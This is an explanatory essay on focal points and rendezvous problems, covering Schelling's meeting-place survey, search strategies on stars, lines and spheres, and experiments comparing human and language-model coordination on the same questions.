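Two friends choosing among four identical cafés need 2.5 days on average to meet, even if they can assign roles. If one of the cafés stood opposite the cathedral, they might both go there on the first morning without assigning roles. For this to work, each must notice the cathedral and expect the other to rely on it.

### Schelling's survey

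Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) describes a man who loses his wife in a department store. He can't choose a place by predicting where she will go, because her choice depends on where she expects him to go, which depends on what he expects of her. They need a place that each finds obvious and expects the other to find obvious too, perhaps the lost-and-found counter. The place should be prominent and unique, so a lost-and-found counter is useless as a meeting place if the store has several.

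Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on an "unscientific sample" of friends, students and others. In some, two parachutists have landed in different places, each with a copy of the same map, and must choose where to meet. In others, people had to name the same side of a coin, tick the same square or write down the same number as their partners. The last column of the table, calculated from Schelling's counts, gives the chance that two people drawn at random from the sample would both have given the most common answer.

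| Puzzle | Most common answer | How many gave it | Chance that two people both gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 | 73% |
| One of 16 squares in a grid | Upper left | 24 of 41 | 34% |
| Any positive number | 1 | Two-fifths | About 15% |
| Any amount of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 | 8% |
| Map with a bridge | The bridge | 7 of 8 | 75% |
| Map with one house and many crossroads | The house | 11 of 15 | 52% |

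These chances are much higher than random choice would give. Two people who each tick one of 16 squares at random match about 6 per cent of the time. But people match on a popular answer less often than its popularity suggests, because both have to choose it. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents went to the lone house, yet two respondents picked at random would have met there only about half the time. The four who preferred a crossroads each chose a different one and met nobody. When Schelling gave people a map with many houses and a single crossroads, most went to the crossroads.

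In the best-known puzzle, you have to meet someone in New York City on a certain date, but neither of you knows the place or the hour, and you can't communicate. Schelling reports that an "absolute majority" chose the information booth at Grand Central Station and that virtually everyone chose noon. The book gives no exact count for either answer. If the majority was 60 per cent, for instance, two randomly paired respondents would both have gone to the booth 36 per cent of the time.

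Schelling's respondents also had a good deal in common, and Grand Central's prominence depended on their habits at the time. Steelman (2005) interviewed Schelling about the survey in *Thomas Schelling*. It dates from the 1950s, when Schelling taught at Yale in New Haven, and many of the questionnaires went to students. Most students in New England then attended men's or women's colleges, so couples often met in New York, where their trains all arrived at Grand Central. By 2005, Schelling said, students almost never gave that answer.

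The question came from a real separation. Schelling was driving across the United States with two college friends and dropped one of them off in San Antonio to buy food. A police officer made Schelling move the car, and because of one-way streets, he took ten minutes to get back. By then the friend had gone. Schelling kept circling until they found each other. The three spent that afternoon each working out, without discussion, where they would meet if it happened again in another city. They all chose the main post office. Every city had exactly one, any police officer could give directions to it, and they were already collecting their letters at main post offices along the route.

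In another version of the map puzzle, player A knew where player B was, but B didn't know where A was, and both knew this. Most people in B's position stayed where they were, while nearly all those in A's position walked the whole way to B. They followed the wait-for-mommy strategy without agreeing on roles beforehand, a possibility that both versions of rendezvous search leave out.

### When geometry picks the place

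In Schelling's puzzles, a place is a good choice only because other people choose it. In some search regions, however, the players can calculate the best meeting place from the region's shape alone.

The simplest example is a star-shaped network, with arms of length 1 joined at a central hub. Two players start at the tips of different arms and walk at speed 1. They are 2 units apart, so the earliest they can meet is time 1, which they achieve if both walk to the hub. This is true even if the star has a thousand arms. With a thousand identical cafés, players would take 500 days on average to meet, even if they had agreed on roles.

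People who always know their own position on a street can find its middle. *Rendezvous Search on the Interval and the Circle* (Howard, 1999) studies two people who start at independent random points on such a street. It solves the problem when starting points are equally likely everywhere, or when they become steadily more likely from one end to the other. In these cases, people who may agree on different roles do no better than people who follow the same instructions.

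Chester and Tütüncü (2004), in *Rendezvous Search on the Labeled Line*, proved that both players should go directly to the centre and wait there. Their proof requires the starting positions to be distributed symmetrically about the centre, and to be no more likely farther from it than closer to it. A bell curve and an even spread along the street both meet these conditions. The same result holds on an infinite line if the players know where they are on it. By contrast, the best symmetric strategy on the unlabelled line is still unknown.

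Two players are on a street that takes 30 minutes to walk from end to end, with every starting point equally likely. If both walk to the centre, they meet when the one who started further from it arrives, which takes 10 minutes on average. If they could see each other and walk straight towards each other, they would need 5 minutes on average. Players who know the street but not each other's positions therefore take only twice as long on average.

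The condition on starting positions is essential. Suppose people on this street nearly always start in one of two small villages, each a quarter of the way from one end and equally likely. The distribution is symmetric, but it peaks away from the centre. Players who go straight to the centre of the street need about 7.5 minutes to meet. They do better if they first look in the middle of their own village and go to the centre of the street only if the other player isn't there. Half the time they start in the same village and meet almost at once, so the average falls to about 4 minutes.

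On Alpern's spinning sphere, the two poles stand out from all other points but not from each other. Astronauts who each choose a pole at random go to different ones half the time, and then face the same difficulty as friends choosing between two identical cafés. The delay is longer, because switching poles means walking halfway round the sphere. If both astronauts mean the same thing by "anticlockwise", their instructions could single out the pole where the ground turns anticlockwise as seen from above. The poles are therefore equivalent only for players who have no common sense of rotation.

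### Distinctions that arise during play

Players can sometimes create a distinction that wasn't there at the start. The economists Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller developed a theory of this in 1990, in which players face the same coordination problem repeatedly and want to match as often as possible. They have no common language for the options, so at first they can only choose at random. After each round they see what both chose, and they can use this history to tell the options apart.

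For example, suppose two friends try to meet at one of three identical cafés, each visiting one a day and learning every evening where the other went. On the first day they choose at random and meet with probability 1/3. If they miss each other, both can identify the one café that neither visited, so they go there on the second day and are certain to meet. The average is (1/3)(1) + (2/3)(2), or 5/3 days. If they don't learn where the other went, the best average is 8/3 days if both follow the same strategy, and still 2 days if they have agreed on roles.

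The trick fails with two cafés because a miss leaves no unvisited café. To meet the next day, one friend must stay and the other switch, but nothing tells them who should do which. They take 2 days on average to meet, so adding a third identical café makes the task easier. With four cafés, a miss leaves two visited and two unvisited, so no single café stands out and the second attempt succeeds at most half the time.

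In rendezvous search, the players usually cannot do this, because a friend who finds nobody in a café doesn't learn where the other friend was. Players who follow Alpern's rule on a line are an exception, because they gain a shared direction when a round fails.

In *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games*, Blume and Gneezy (2000) tested whether players learn optimally in repeated coordination games. They found evidence of optimal learning only when the task made small mental demands and players had limited information. Irrelevant information and greater complexity both hindered learning. Even when exactly one strategy was optimal, players did not reliably use it.

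This weakens the theory as a prediction of what people will do. In Crawford and Haller's model, extra history can only help, since players may ignore it. With real players, extra history can also hurt, because each detail is another possible clue and two people may pick different ones.

### How people find a focal point

Economists disagree about how two people reason their way to the same focal point. Cognitive hierarchy theory starts with what people would choose without thinking about anyone else. A player who reasons one step further predicts that choice and copies it, a player who reasons two steps further predicts the copying, and so on. In the theory of team reasoning, each player asks which rule would work best if both followed it, and then follows that rule.

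The two accounts can predict different choices. Suppose three of the four cafés are equally charming and the fourth is dismal. Someone who wants a pleasant coffee avoids the fourth. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, each friend expects the other to be in one of the charming cafés and so goes to one too, giving them a one in three chance of meeting. Friends who use team reasoning notice that only the dismal café can be singled out, and both go there.

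In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) tested the two theories in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with around 50 participants and a set of 14 multiple-choice questions in each city. People told to "pick" simply chose an answer, those told to "guess" predicted the choice of another participant drawn at random, and those told to "coordinate" tried to choose the same answer as a partner. If cognitive hierarchy theory is right, the answers people pick should largely determine what they guess and how they coordinate. Team reasoning, by contrast, allows them to coordinate on an answer that few would pick.

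Researchers measure success with the coordination index, the probability that two different participants, chosen at random, gave the same answer. If n people answer and m of them choose a particular option, that option adds m(m−1)/(n(n−1)) to the index. In Schelling's coin question, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails, so the index is (36 × 35 + 6 × 5)/(42 × 41), or about 0.75. To compare questions with different numbers of options, researchers multiply the index by the number of options. Random choice then scores about 1, and the coin question scores 1.5.

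One experiment strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues later used a language model to sort the answers by the feature that made them stand out (*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, 2026). In Amsterdam, people who picked or guessed leaned towards options at an extreme, while those told to coordinate moved towards another kind of option and matched more often. That shift fits team reasoning better than cognitive hierarchy theory, in which coordination builds on people's first inclinations.

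A simpler possible explanation is that players assume their partner chooses completely at random and make the best reply to that. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, designed games in which this explanation and team reasoning predict different choices. The results did not fit the simpler explanation.

### Language models on the same questions

Aharon and colleagues gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 language models, asking each question 90 times with the options in three orders. Their main results cover seven open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025 (three versions of Llama, two of Qwen and two of GPT-oss). These models matched more often than people did when the instruction was simply to pick. When they had to guess or coordinate, they were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. On the Nottingham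 questions, the models tended to choose central options, while people used a wider range of clues, including cultural ones.

The researchers varied the amount of reasoning only in the two GPT-oss models, where more reasoning did not help and sometimes made the results worse. The larger model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list, which does not help if the partner sees the list in a different order. But with a short prompt asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched or outperformed people on both sets of questions. The models may therefore have had the relevant knowledge but not used it to predict a partner's choice.

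### Do people find each other?

Nearly all these experiments test a single choice, so the coordination index measures only the probability of meeting at the first step. Someone who waits in vain at Grand Central at noon must decide whether to stay or try the Empire State Building, and the other person faces the same decision. Schelling's respondents didn't have to say what they would do next. Blume and Gneezy's players did continue after a miss, but in an abstract game that involved no travel.

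Schelling wrote that the couple in the department store have a much better chance of meeting at an obvious place than by searching at random. The survey makes this plausible, but it didn't compare the two methods. A fair comparison would also include better search strategies, such as choosing at random whether to stay put or tour the possible places, and would measure how long each pair took to meet.

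No published experiment seems to have done this with people who physically search for each other. The closest case is a television programme, ABC News' *Game theory. Lost in New York* (2006), in which twelve strangers had to find each other in the city without knowing where to look. ABC News' *Mission Impossible*, an article about what appears to be the same test, reports that they set out in six pairs from different parts of New York. They were at a loss at first, but then all six pairs began to think of landmarks and transport hubs, including the Empire State Building, Grand Central, Penn Station and Times Square. These were the right kind of place, but with at least four candidates, the pairs still had to decide where to go first and how long to wait.
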